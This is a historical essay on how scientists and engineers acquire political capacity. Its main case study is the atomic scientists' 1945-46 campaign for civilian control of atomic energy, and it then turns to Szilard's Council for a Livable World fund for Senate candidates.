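# How technical communities acquire political capacity to govern their own technology

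## What is political capacity, and why did scientists and engineers avoid politics?

Political capacity is a group's lasting ability to change or block public decisions. Trade unions and doctors' associations have had it for generations. Scientists mostly acquired it late, usually because a government had moved to control something they were making. American physicists organised over atomic energy in 1945, molecular biologists over recombinant DNA (DNA that combines material from different organisms) in the 1970s, and cryptographers over encryption in the 1990s. In the 2020s the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, organisations and funders whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI, began to build its own political organisations.

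A petition can change one decision but leave the group with nothing to build on for the next. A group that starts from scratch each time has little lasting political capacity, even if distinguished people sign its petitions.

Political capacity consists of organisation, political skill, allies, leverage and access. Organisation means members, money and a way to agree on a common position. Young researchers in Philadelphia and the Boston area formed the American Association of Scientific Workers in 1937 and 1938. The association had the members, but a quarrel over a peace resolution split them in early 1940 and weakened it politically, according to Temple University Libraries' *American Association of Scientific Workers Records*. Political skill means knowing who decides, when they decide and which arguments they will accept. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel wanted the Reagan administration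 not to censor university research. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) describes how the panel told officials worried about Soviet arms that openness would serve American security better than secrecy.

Allies are people outside the group who want the same outcome. When the anthropologist Franz Boas launched a committee to defend democracy and intellectual freedom in the late 1930s, he recruited five college presidents and nine deans alongside his fellow scientists, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Scientists, Educators Form Body to Promote Democracy, Intellectual Freedom*. Leverage is whatever makes officials act on advice, such as votes, money, lawsuits, publicity or refusal to work. In 1987, some mathematicians asked colleagues at the American Mathematical Society's annual meeting to boycott military research. Their colleagues declined,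 which Los Angeles Times' *When Scientists Leave the Laboratory* attributes partly to the Defense Department being the field's largest funder. Access is a regular route to decision-makers. The 1982 panel had it from the start because its members came from government and industry as well as from organised science.

Groups combine these parts in two broad ways: inside advice, through official committees and private access to decision-makers, and outside pressure, through the press, the public, elections or the courts.

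Governing a technology means deciding who may do the work, what they may publish, build or sell, and who answers for the harm. Lobbying for research funds is a different activity. In August 1982 the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optics conference in San Diego, because it thought some had military uses and scientists from the Soviet bloc would be in the audience. A bigger research budget would not have helped the blocked authors. Gieryn shows that the two aims can call for opposite arguments. The Academy's panel described university research as basic knowledge, remote from weapons, when it argued against controls, but as the foundation of American technological leadership when hinting at better funding.

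Scientists worry mostly about money. *Funding Cuts, Public Trust, and AI Dominate Concerns for Physical Scientists* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that physical scientists surveyed by the American Institute of Physics in 2026 named shrinking federal research spending as their top concern for the future. But practice at budget lobbying may not help them much in a fight over control, because lobbyists seek an agency's goodwill, and a fight over control often means opposing the agency that funds them.

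### Why technical people kept out of politics

In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the sociologist Robert Merton listed four norms that scientists feel bound by: they should judge claims by impersonal criteria, treat findings as common property, suspend belief until the evidence is in, and be disinterested. Disinterestedness in this sense rests on checking by fellow experts, which Merton called "rigorous policing", rather than on personal selflessness. He thought this checking made fraud rare because it left a cheat little to gain, and he saw no good evidence that scientists are more honest than other people.

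Scientists can police one another only when they can check one another's work. Merton warned that when scientists deal mainly with lay people, the temptation to abuse expert authority grows, because the public often cannot tell genuine claims to that authority from false ones. Politics consists largely of dealing with lay people. A physicist who testifies before a congressional committee has left the only audience that could catch a mistake, and colleagues could understandably find this suspect. Merton did not derive a rule against politics from the norm. His essay describes scientists who had come to think of science as "in society but not of it" until the political attacks of the 1930s forced them out of that isolation.

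Technical people also depended on employers and funders who could punish them. The National Academies' *Evolution of American Engineering*, drawing on the historian Edwin Layton, reports that by the start of the twentieth century most American engineers worked for corporations, and their professional societies had become largely subordinate to the industries that employed their members. Leading scientists were closer to being partners of the powerful. The Wilson Quarterly's *Scientists, Business, and the State, 1890-1960* summarises the historian Patrick McGrath's account, in which an elite group of scientists formed a profitable alliance with corporate, political and military leaders from the 1890s. The alliance raised these scientists' standing in public policy, so they had more to lose by falling out with their partners.

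A recent survey shows the same dependence. SciOPS, a survey panel at Arizona State University, asked academic scientists about the period since January 2025, and 85% called the changes in federal science policy "very negative". Yet 55% had edited keywords in their research proposals. *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, an article in The Conversation by two of the researchers, adds that 43% had warned students or collaborators to be careful what they said in public. The survey is small, with 280 respondents, and it measures caution about grants and careers more than attitudes to politics. Still, the figures suggest that dislike of a policy does not turn into public opposition on its own.

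Scientists and engineers also avoided politics because they believed that facts persuade by themselves. *The lure of rationality* (Simis, Madden and colleagues, 2016) traces this belief partly to scientific training, which leads scientists to expect that the public can and does process information rationally. Communication researchers call the underlying idea the deficit model, which holds that people disagree with experts because they lack knowledge, so experts need only supply it. The evidence has not supported the model, but someone who believes it has no reason to count votes or look for allies, because they expect a clear enough explanation to persuade people.

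The history of American engineers is the best evidence that this aversion to politics is not a fixed trait of technical people. In the late nineteenth century, their local clubs lobbied openly for clean water, smoke abatement and better roads, but by about 1910 most had stopped. Mannikko (1997), in *Brothers Professionally and Socially*, argues that the campaigns had served to win public recognition of engineering as a learned profession, and that engineers lost the motive to campaign once they had it. The clubs had meanwhile promoted an ideal of the engineer as a dispassionate man of science who stayed out of politics. Their leaders in the 1880s professed this ideal while lobbying hard, but the next generation believed it. In 1914 the president of the Philadelphia club complained that it had done nothing noteworthy in civic affairs for years.

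Corporate employment spread over the same period, so Mannikko's explanation is hard to separate from Layton's, and both may be right. Education may now also discourage engineers from taking part in politics. The sociologist Erin Cech surveyed more than 300 engineering students at four institutions and concluded that colleges may be creating a "culture of disengagement" from public welfare, according to NSPE's *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014).

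Many scientists ignored the taboo on politics well before the atomic bomb. American scientists entered the 1930s politically conservative or uninvolved, Foster writes in *Science With a Social Conscience*, a review of Peter Kuznick's *Beyond the Laboratory*, the standard history of the period. Then the Depression put some of them out of work, while the public blamed them for machines that destroyed jobs. Kuznick finds that an influential part of the profession gave up its antipathy to politics for an ethic of social reform. In December 1938, judging by the date of The Harvard Crimson's *Resolution Urges Scientists to War On Fascist Forces* (1938), 1,284 American scientists published a manifesto against the Nazi position on science. The signers, who included 64 members of the National Academy of Sciences, called an attack on free thought, even in theoretical physics, an attack on democracy.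 The Jewish Telegraphic Agency printed the full text in *Manifesto by 1284 Noted U.S. Scientists Denounces Racialism, Fascist Position on Science*.

These scientists had numbers, eminence and some allies, but much less leverage. Leaders of their profession were lobbying the Roosevelt administration for research money at the time and getting little. Approval of political involvement is also common today. Pew Research Center's *How Scientists Engage the Public* (2015) found that 87% of American scientists think it important to take part in policy debates, but that figure doesn't show how many know how to do it.

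### Where science stops and politics starts

Scientists who do enter politics usually insist that some part of what they say is still science. Gieryn called the way they draw that line "boundary work." In public, scientists attribute to science whichever characteristics distinguish it from a particular rival. John Tyndall, who lectured to Victorian London on behalf of science, called it empirical and useful when he was competing with the Church, and abstract and theoretical when he was competing with engineers. Gieryn expects boundary work when a profession wants to expand into another's territory, exclude rivals who claim the same title, or protect its autonomy by blaming outsiders for bad consequences. The last of these matters most in a fight over regulation, where "we only do the research" is a boundary claim. The historian Alex Wellerstein makes a related point about the Cold War when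 he says that people feel a need to call science apolitical only when the case is hard to make.

Gieryn's concept explains why a line is convenient but not whether it is right. The 1982 panel maintained that open scientific communication accounted for a very small part of the technology reaching the Soviet Union, and that the main sources were legal equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade. This factual claim was convenient for universities, but it could also have been true. Gieryn explicitly left it to the public and legislators to judge whether the panel's advice was good for national security, so finding out whether campaigning scientists told the truth requires a different method.

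In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke classifies experts by how they affect the range of choices. An issue advocate tries to narrow the range, often to a single preferred outcome, while an honest broker tries to clarify or widen it and leaves the decision to others. If a visitor asks where to eat, an advocate recommends a favourite restaurant and a broker describes all the restaurants in town. Pielke's two other roles are the pure scientist, who avoids engagement, and the science arbiter, who answers factual questions. He regards advocacy as healthy in a democracy but criticises stealth issue advocates, who push a policy while pretending only to report the science. He doubts that one person can be an honest broker on a heated subject and thinks committees are better suited to the role.

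Sheila Jasanoff, in *Speaking Honestly to Power*, her 2008 review of Pielke's book for American Scientist, replied that experts sometimes serve the public best by narrowing the choices. Her example is the 1984 British report on embryo research, which drew a limit at 14 days, before which researchers could work on embryos under state regulation. The limit settled a bitter moral dispute in a way that most people could live with. This is a strong objection to any general rule that experts should widen options, but a weaker one to Pielke's complaint about stealth, because an expert can narrow the choices openly. The atomic scientists of 1945 and most of the groups that followed them were open issue advocates, and had to find out how advocacy would affect their standing.

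### Technical credibility and three ways to test it

A person has technical credibility when even people who dislike their politics believe their technical statements. People can succeed politically without it. George Combe, the leading advocate of phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, claimed to read character from the bumps on the skull, and he used this claim to lobby successfully for rehabilitation programmes in prisons. But scientists still excluded him. Edinburgh University denied him its chair of logic, the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely allowed discussion of phrenology, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused him a section.

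Three tests make the idea usable across different periods.

The first is whether the campaign's technical claims held up. Later measurements, events or declassified records can support them. Failed predictions count against them, as does evidence that campaigners left out doubts they admitted to one another. Warnings are hard to judge, because if the disaster never came, the warning may have been wrong or people may have heeded it. The fairest evidence is therefore a specific statement, such as a number or a mechanism, that somebody could check without waiting for the disaster.

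The second test is whether officials and opponents kept consulting the group. Invitations to testify and seats on advisory committees count in its favour if they continue after the fight, especially if they come from the losing side. Being dropped by officials counts against it. Neither sign is conclusive, because a government can punish people whose facts it still believes and can consult people it doesn't believe for show.

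The third test, which Combe failed, is whether colleagues accepted the group's technical statements. The best evidence that they did would be that specialists who opposed the campaign kept using the campaigners' technical work. Evidence that they did not would be that colleagues dismissed this work as propaganda, or that journals and societies refused to accept it. Agreement among the campaigners' friends proves little either way. Experiments on trust can show how strangers react when a scientist takes sides, but these tests concern people who had to deal with the group for years.

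### American lawmaking and election money

Most of these campaigns took place in the United States, where stopping a law is much easier than passing one. After a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to a committee. Most bills die there because the chair never brings them to a vote. If the committee takes up a bill, it may hold hearings, then amends the text and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. In the Senate, 60 of the 100 members must normally agree to end debate, so a minority can stop most bills. Both chambers must pass identical text. The president can then sign or veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A bill lapses if it is still unfinished when the two-year Congress ends.

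At a hearing, committee members question witnesses, usually in public. The hearing itself does not decide anything, but the testimony becomes part of a record that staff, journalists and sometimes judges use later. The majority party picks most of the witnesses. An invitation to testify gives a technical group access to the committee, and staff may phone a useful witness afterwards about the wording of the bill.

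Preemption occurs when a national law overrides state or local rules on the same subject. Congress can write it explicitly into a statute, or a court can infer it. A group that has won a strict state law can lose it to a weak national one, but a group that faces different ordinances in every city may want a national law mainly to preempt those ordinances.

Federal law also separates the organisations that study policy, lobby for it and spend on elections:

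| Type | Lobbying | Elections | Donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, or 501(c)(3) | Limited | May not support or oppose candidates | Unlimited and tax-deductible |
| Lobbying nonprofit, or 501(c)(4) | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | May spend independently, if this is not its main activity | Unlimited, not deductible; donors' names usually private |
| Political action committee (PAC) | Not its purpose | May give a candidate up to $5,000 per election | Up to $5,000 a year from each person; larger donors' names public |
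| Super PAC | Not its purpose | May spend unlimited sums, but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them | Unlimited, including from companies and unions; larger donors' names public |

The same backers often run several of these, with a charity for research, a nonprofit for lobbying and a super PAC for elections. Money can move between some of them. When a lobbying nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the public filing has to name the nonprofit, but the nonprofit's donors may never appear.

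## How did atomic scientists win civilian control of atomic energy in 1946?

The scientists who built the atomic bomb worked for the Manhattan Project, the US Army's secret wartime programme, at Chicago, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Los Alamos in New Mexico and several other sites. Some of them worried about the bomb's political consequences long before anyone used it. Because the project was secret, they could at first take their concerns only to the officials in charge, and these efforts failed.

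The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met both Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in the summer of 1944. He expected an arms race with the Soviet Union and wanted to tell the Soviets about the bomb early, as a first step towards an agreement between countries to open their weapons work to one another. According to *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024), Roosevelt showed some interest, but Churchill refused and told his science adviser that Bohr "ought to be confined". That September the two leaders turned down Bohr's proposal and put in writing that they might use the bomb on Japan.

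In June 1945 James Franck, a refugee physicist at Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, and six colleagues sent the government the Franck Report. It argued that a surprise attack on a Japanese city would set off an arms race, and that the United States should first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations. A committee under Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked its four scientific advisers whether any demonstration could end the war as effectively as bombing cities. The advisers, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, said they could think of none. Von Hippel points out that the committee did not ask what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack, the concern that had prompted the report.

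In July, Manhattan Project scientists petitioned President Truman not to bomb Japan unless he had published his peace terms and given the Japanese a chance to surrender. The petition, quoted in the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, had no more effect than the report. Drueding's history of the movement, *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (2004), is based largely on Alice Kimball Smith's standard account. Drueding finds that these failures and the senior advisers' public silence drove the laboratory staff into politics.

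After Hiroshima, atomic scientists formed associations at most of the big laboratories. For two months they said little in public because the War Department had asked them not to speak. But they already agreed that other countries could repeat the experiments and would soon build the bomb, and that only international control could prevent an arms race.

### The fight over the May-Johnson bill

On 3 October 1945 Truman asked Congress to act quickly on a bill that the War Department had drafted. The May-Johnson bill, sponsored by Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, would have set up a part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy. Serving military officers could have held both full-time posts. The commission would have had custody of all ores, plants, patents and technical information related to atomic energy, and power over any research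 that involved splitting atoms, however small the scale.

May's committee held one day of hearings, on 9 October, and heard from supporters such as General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. At about the same time, Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, brought copies of the bill to Chicago, where scientists met that evening to discuss it. They disliked its secrecy rules and its neglect of peaceful uses, but the impression it would make abroad alarmed them most. Howard Curtis of Oak Ridge thought a foreign scientist would conclude that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way".

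Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence tried to stop the revolt with a public telegram on 11 October, vouching for the bill as the work of experienced people, but the telegram made the revolt worse. Herbert Anderson, a Los Alamos physicist who was visiting Chicago when the copies arrived, had already written that his confidence in these leaders was shaken: "I believe that these worthy men were duped." According to an unconfirmed rumour, Groves had described the bill to the advisers without mentioning possible military control.

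The laboratories reacted differently to the bill because they had experienced wartime secrecy differently. At Chicago and Oak Ridge, the Army had kept scientists from discussing their work with colleagues in other sections. They didn't want the bill to make such rules permanent, and they trusted the senior men least. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had insisted on free discussion within the laboratory, so his staff had suffered less from secrecy and trusted him more when he told them he was working to improve the bill.

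Szilard, the physicist Edward Condon and the Nobel prize-winning chemist Harold Urey denounced the decision to hold only one day of hearings, and scientists went to Washington to lobby members of Congress. May gave way and held a second day on 18 October. Szilard and Anderson testified against the bill, and Compton, who had not signed the telegram, criticised its secrecy provisions. Oppenheimer still wanted Congress to pass the bill, with an amendment to protect research, although he had told a congressional committee that "you could do almost anything under that bill".

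His remark described the bill better than the scientists' complaint that it would hand atomic energy to the Army. The bill allowed military officers to hold the top posts but did not require it, and Drueding does not regard it as an open grab for military power. The bill was dangerous because it set so few limits on whoever held those posts.

Congress received many letters and telegrams. The House committee, "flooded with scientists' protests" according to Time's *The Guilty Men*, began rewriting the bill. Some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan delayed the bill with a procedural manoeuvre, as Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill* records. Truman's adviser John Snyder told him that the bill gave too little weight to peaceful research. The administration began to withdraw its support in early November,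 and by December the bill had failed.

The scientists stopped the bill in only about two months, with help from a president who was having second thoughts and a senator who knew the rules. Both men could do things that the scientists could not achieve by sending telegrams, but neither moved against the bill until the scientists had made it controversial.

### Building an organisation and finding allies

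By 15 October a handful of scientists were working from a Washington hotel. People from the main laboratories then founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The *FAS Public Interest Report* (2000) dates the founding to 31 October. The federation began with a small office and one secretary. Of the 23 delegates at the office that November, only six were 35 or older. Their youth seems to have helped. Members of Congress and journalists were curious to meet the people who had made the bomb, few of whom had been in a newspaper before.

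The Federation quickly found allies with members in every congressional district, whereas the scientists themselves were concentrated in a few laboratories and universities. In November it joined eleven civic groups to create the National Committee on Atomic Information, which supplied speakers and pamphlets to churches, unions and the League of Women Voters. The committee had sold 30,000 copies of one leaflet, *Education for Survival*, by June 1946. The General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Farm Bureau, a veterans' organisation and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation, also backed civilian control. The League of Women Voters made civilian and international control the first items on its two-year agenda, and young Congregationalists acted out the Senate hearings at a summer conference for 300 delegates.

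Tax law made it hard to pay for the lobbying. The National Committee could take tax-exempt gifts as an educational group, but this meant it could not campaign openly for a bill. Its leaflet did tell readers to press their representatives for action. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Albert Einstein chaired, raised nearly $100,000 with its first appeal in 1946. It was also tax-exempt, so it could spend the money on pamphlets but could not give any to the Federation, whose members talked to senators. The Federation spent only about $23,000 between January and August of that year and still owed $10,000 by September.

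Arthur Compton objected to how the scientists presented themselves. He said that if they had to comment on the bill's administrative or political side, they should make clear that they spoke "in their capacity as citizens". Privately he complained to his brother that "some of our scientific boys" had confused matters by taking their views to Congress. Three Chicago scientists, David Hill, Eugene Rabinowitch and John Simpson, gave the movement's answer in Life magazine on 29 October. They wrote that scientists, having helped man take his first step into a new world, "have the responsibility of warning and advising him".

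This gave scientists a reason to speak up, but it did not settle how much weight their political opinions deserved. The New York Times thought that on foreign policy an atomic scientist had no more authority than an "intelligent doctor or carpenter". Smith, who was sympathetic to the movement, also thought the public might stop respecting science if scientists drew opposite political conclusions from what they called scientific facts. About 200 supporters of the May-Johnson bill from Los Angeles, mostly at universities and research institutions, did follow Compton's rule. They signed a letter to Truman and Congress as "private citizens", Oppenheimer among them. The label probably made little difference, since Washington would hardly have cared about the letter if none of the signers had been scientists.

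### Physics lessons and the McMahon bill

In the Senate, a special committee led by Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, took over the subject. Condon became its scientific adviser. For most of November and December, scientists taught the senators basic nuclear physics, and were also the main witnesses when open hearings began on 27 November. On 20 December McMahon introduced his own bill, which the scientists' groups had strongly influenced.

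The lessons gave the scientists regular access to the people writing the law, but did not convince the senators of the movement's most important technical point, that there was no secret to keep. Time's *All Over Again* reported that after five months of argument the senators still agreed that the United States should keep "the secret". They were arguing about whether civilians or soldiers should guard it.

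The table compares the two bills with the law that Congress finally passed.

| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Part-time; officers could hold the full-time posts of administrator and deputy | Full-time, salaried civilians | Five full-time civilians, with a Military Liaison Committee and an officer in charge of military applications |
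| Secrecy | Commission could make any information secret at its source | Basic science open to all | Data on weapons, fissionable material and atomic power secret unless the commission released them |
| Heaviest penalties | 30 years and $300,000, in the fullest account | No heavier than under the Espionage Act | Death or life imprisonment |
| Peaceful uses | A general instruction to encourage research | Equal mention with military uses | Licences for civilian use, after a report to Congress |
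| Future international agreements | No provision | Would override the law | Would override the law |

Accounts of the penalties in the May-Johnson bill disagree. Drueding lists up to ten years in prison and $100,000 for breaking the security rules, and up to 30 years and $300,000 for passing on information with intent to endanger American interests. Atomic Archive gives only the lower level, ten years and $100,000. The National WWII Museum gives the same $100,000 fine but five years in prison, which is probably a mistake, since the other two accounts agree on ten.

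### The spy scare and the price of the law

In early February 1946 McMahon's bill looked safe. Truman (1946) wrote to McMahon on 1 February, praising the hearings and supporting a civilian commission. James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, had complained that the bill provided no military liaison, but Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, testified unenthusiastically for civilian control on 14 February.

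Two days later the press reported that authorities in Ottawa had arrested 22 people on charges of passing information, some of it about the bomb, to the Soviet Union. Letters to Congress in support of the bill almost stopped. Groves said in a statement that Senate hearings and "loose talk among irresponsible scientists" had leaked more about the bomb in four weeks than had escaped during the whole war. Opponents could now present the scientists' call for a freer exchange of information as a reason to suspect them.

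On 12 March Vandenberg, whose delaying tactics had helped the scientists in the autumn, proposed a military committee that could take up anything it thought relevant to "the common defense and security" and look into all the commission's business. The Federation's supporters objected, but it was Thorfin Hogness, a chemist from Chicago, who got the amendment changed. He arrived in Washington on 19 March, talked to McMahon and Condon, and obtained a meeting with General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's Chief of Staff. Eisenhower favoured limits on the military's role, and with his support Hogness negotiated new wording directly with Vandenberg.

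The new version confined the military committee to "military applications", made it answer to the civilian secretaries of war and the navy, and replaced its right to examine everything with a right to be "fully informed". McMahon's committee accepted it on 2 April, with McMahon abstaining. None of the scientists' groups formally approved it, and some members thought Hogness could have got more, but the groups did not oppose it. Hogness showed more political skill than anyone else in the campaign, because he saw that the senator would listen to the country's most popular soldier and that narrowing the vague clause would be easier than removing it.

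The scientists lost more in April, when senators renamed the section on "Dissemination of Information" "Control of Information" and made atomic data secret until the commission released them. The early draft had allowed anyone to share basic scientific information freely. Y-12 National Security Complex's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed* notes that the section allowing this was missing from the final version. The Federation's leaders decided to set aside their objections and press for quick passage. The Senate approved the bill by voice vote on 1 June.

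The House was more hostile. Representative J. Parnell Thomas of New Jersey circulated a report by an investigator for the House Un-American Activities Committee, which accused Oak Ridge scientists of subversion, citing, among other things, their support for world government and their letters to colleagues abroad. On 20 July the House passed the bill by 265 votes to 79, with 71 amendments, and its version would have put a military representative on the commission. When senators and representatives met to settle the differences, the senators, led by Vandenberg, refused to accept a soldier as commissioner, and Time reported that the House backed down. Both chambers approved the compromise on 26 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

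The final text, U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), allows death or life imprisonment for passing on secret data only if the offender intended to injure the United States and the jury recommends the sentence. Otherwise the maximum is 20 years in prison, a $20,000 fine or both. The act also bans exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declares that effective international safeguards exist. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) must report on a person's "character, associations, and loyalty" before that person can see secret data.

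Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist in the movement, told The Harvard Crimson that the law gave only "the appearance of civilian control." He argued partly that the commission had to share its information with the military committee but got nothing back, although the Act also requires the committee to keep the commission fully informed. His broader concern about military influence was better supported, because the military committee could decide which matters counted as military, and the two secretaries could take its complaints to the president. Still, civilians would own the bomb factories and, unless the president directed otherwise, the bombs, which was partly why Groves had opposed the bill.

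The scientists had to concede much more to pass a law than to block one. They had blocked the May-Johnson bill in the autumn without giving up anything, but to get the McMahon bill through two chambers and a conference during a spy scare, they accepted secrecy by default and heavier penalties than those in the May-Johnson bill.

### Why international control failed

Most of the campaigners cared about the domestic law mainly because a bad one might spoil an international agreement. In January 1946 such an agreement seemed close. The State Department had appointed a board under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, with Oppenheimer as its chief scientist. The board proposed an international authority that would run all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to power plants, so that any such work by a country on its own would be evidence of a violation.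 Willy Higinbotham, the Federation's chairman, later recalled how members took up the plan: "[We] clasped the new bible in our hands and went out to ring doorbells."

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. "We're lost," Oppenheimer said when he heard. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators, and he changed the plan's tone so that it was plainly directed at the Soviet Union. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, refused to give up the veto and instead proposed that all countries pledge to destroy their bombs within three months. In September, a committee of scientists from several countries, including the Soviet Union, agreed that control was technically possible but carefully avoided saying whether it was politically possible. The diplomats made no further progress and declared a deadlock in the spring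 of 1948.

The methods that had worked on Congress did not work in the international talks, because constituents such as churchwomen in Ohio could frighten a congressman but not Stalin. The scientists also used less of their influence than they might have. They made no public comment on Baruch's appointment for fear of damaging the talks, and left the manoeuvring to Oppenheimer. They pressed for the foreign delegates to receive more technical information because they believed that anyone who knew the facts would reach the same conclusion as Lilienthal's board. The September report suggests that this was true of scientists but not of governments.

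Better politics might not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a bomb project in 1943 and gave it the highest priority after Hiroshima. Von Hippel concludes that Bohr's fears were correct, and the arms race bears them out. But it is unclear whether Bohr's remedy would have worked, because nobody tried it.

### Loyalty investigations

Thomas's attack in July 1946 frightened the Federation into policing itself. Higinbotham began to check members' statements for signs of the Communist Party line. On 26 July two people from the Federation, one of them probably Higinbotham, met the Attorney General, who offered to have suspected communists investigated. The historian Jessica Wang found the account of this meeting in FBI files. Two days later the National Committee on Atomic Information dismissed its director, Daniel Melcher, saying it wanted someone better known, and 13 of its 14 staff resigned.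 The dismissal and resignations cut off much of the movement's link to the churches and unions.

In March 1948 Thomas, by then chairman of the Un-American Activities Committee, called Condon, who ran the National Bureau of Standards, "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". The committee never produced evidence of disloyalty, and the Atomic Energy Commission cleared him that July, but he remained under suspicion when he moved to industry and then to a university. Less famous people had fewer defenders. The computer pioneer John Mauchly lost his clearance in January 1950 because somebody claimed to have seen his name on a petition for civilian control of atomic energy, which Congress had made law in 1946.

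Much atomic work now required a government clearance, so investigators could punish scientists for legal political activity. In May 1948 four members of a sister organisation of the Federation proposed that it sort all its public statements into scientific facts, disputed matters and personal opinions, and keep its name off the last two. Compton had asked for something similar in 1945, and the movement had refused.

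Money was also running out, and while some members now wanted a world government, others wanted an alliance against the Soviet Union. The Emergency Committee stopped raising funds in June 1948, partly because its members could no longer agree on what to say. The investigations were therefore one of several causes of the decline. They got worse after 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to giving the Soviet Union the design of the Nagasaki bomb.

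### Did people still believe the atomic scientists?

The campaign's central technical claim, that other countries would soon have the bomb, mostly held up, as the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Fuchs's spying complicates this, since the secrets he passed on were evidently worth stealing. But the theft probably affected when the Soviets succeeded more than whether they would, and the scientists had argued only that secrecy could not preserve the American monopoly for long.

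The scientists were less careful elsewhere. Lilienthal's board had relied on "denaturing", which meant adding contaminants to fissionable material so that it could fuel a power plant but not a bomb. The evidence that this worked was weak, and many scientists doubted it. A committee that included Oppenheimer warned that denaturing could not be relied on to delay bomb-making by even a year unless there was good reason to think that no plants existed to reverse it. The movement promoted the board's plan anyway. The Emergency Committee also sent out a flier listing six points that "all atomic scientists" accepted. Only the first three were technical: that bombs were cheap to make, that there was no defence against them and that there was no secret to keep. The others included the claim that international control and an end to war were the only solution. The flier presented these as agreed science,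 which came close to what Pielke calls stealth issue advocacy.

Officials kept consulting physicists, but they preferred those who had not campaigned. The Act created a General Advisory Committee whose nine civilian members included Oppenheimer, Fermi and Conant, all of whom had backed the May-Johnson bill. The campaigners kept some access and leverage for a while. When conservative senators tried to block Lilienthal's appointment as the commission's first chairman in 1947, Karl Compton, Arthur's brother, warned that many scientists might leave atomic work if the Senate rejected him, according to Time's *By Their Words*. The Senate confirmed him. Louis Ridenour, a veteran of the McMahon campaign, could press the commission through his friend Robert Bacher, a commissioner. By 1948, however, Ridenour was writing furious letters about the commission's fear of offending conservatives in Congress,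 according to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*. Serving as an adviser did not protect Oppenheimer either, and in 1954 the commission voted four to one to deny him his clearance.

The movement fared best among fellow scientists. Its opponents within physics attacked its methods and politics but did not dispute its physics. Arthur Compton wrote the introduction to *One World or None*, the movement's best-selling book, and Oppenheimer contributed to it. Elmer Davis, a journalist who ridiculed the book's political chapters, found its contributors "convincing" when they kept to their own field. When Thomas attacked Condon, the American Physical Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science publicly defended him.

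## How did physicists turn one campaign into lasting institutions?

The fight over the 1946 act left the Federation of American Scientists in debt and without most of its allies in the churches and unions. Physicists spent the next forty years building organisations that could outlast a single campaign. They created a fund for Senate candidates, sat on permanent advisory committees and founded public-interest groups. In the 1980s they used their professional society to check the technical basis of missile defence.

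### Money for Senate candidates

Leo Szilard, who had helped start the revolt against the May-Johnson bill, founded the Council for a Livable World in June 1962 because he no longer believed that good arguments were enough. In a memorandum to possible supporters, he complained that able members of Congress would analyse the arms race lucidly in private and then add that they couldn't say so in public. Scientists who brought them "the sweet voice of reason" without votes or campaign contributions "would be heard, but they might not be listened to". Szilard thought contributions alone would also fail. He didn't explain why, but he wanted the visitors to help officials with the more complex issues, and money alone couldn't do that.

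Szilard then worked out how much a small group could give. If 20,000 people with an average income of $10,000 gave 1% of their income, they would raise $2 million a year, and at 2% they would raise $4 million. Lanouette and Grufman (2012), in *Leo Szilard and the Founding of Council for a Livable World*, explain why he aimed the money at the Senate. Treaties need the Senate's approval, each state has two senators regardless of population, and senators serve six-year terms, so helping to win a seat in a small western state was a cheap way to gain a vote for arms control. Council for a Livable World's *Washington Bulletin* (1973) later put the cost of a Senate campaign at between $150,000 and well over $2 million. At the lowest of those costs, one year of 1% gifts would have paid for 13 campaigns.

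Szilard had thought he needed 25,000 people to pledge 2% of their income before he could begin, but by late February 1962 only about 400 had done so. If they earned what he assumed, their pledges were worth about $80,000 a year. The Council still recommended three Senate candidates that autumn. Supporters wrote cheques to the candidates but sent them through the Council, so the candidates could see who had organised the money. George McGovern of South Dakota received over $20,000, and the other two received over $10,000 and over $4,000. All three won, McGovern by a few hundred votes.

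With a margin that small, $20,000 could easily have decided the election, but so could several other factors. According to Realtime1960s' *George McGovern to Run for U.S. Senate in South Dakota*, President Kennedy and his brother Robert both urged McGovern to run. He had also lost the state's other Senate seat in 1960 by only 15,000 votes out of 305,000. So the Council's money may have been necessary, but it was not sufficient. The two other victories are weaker evidence, because a fund that picks promising candidates will often back winners whether or not its money matters. McGovern already supported arms control, so the Council probably had more effect on who sat in the Senate than on senators' views.

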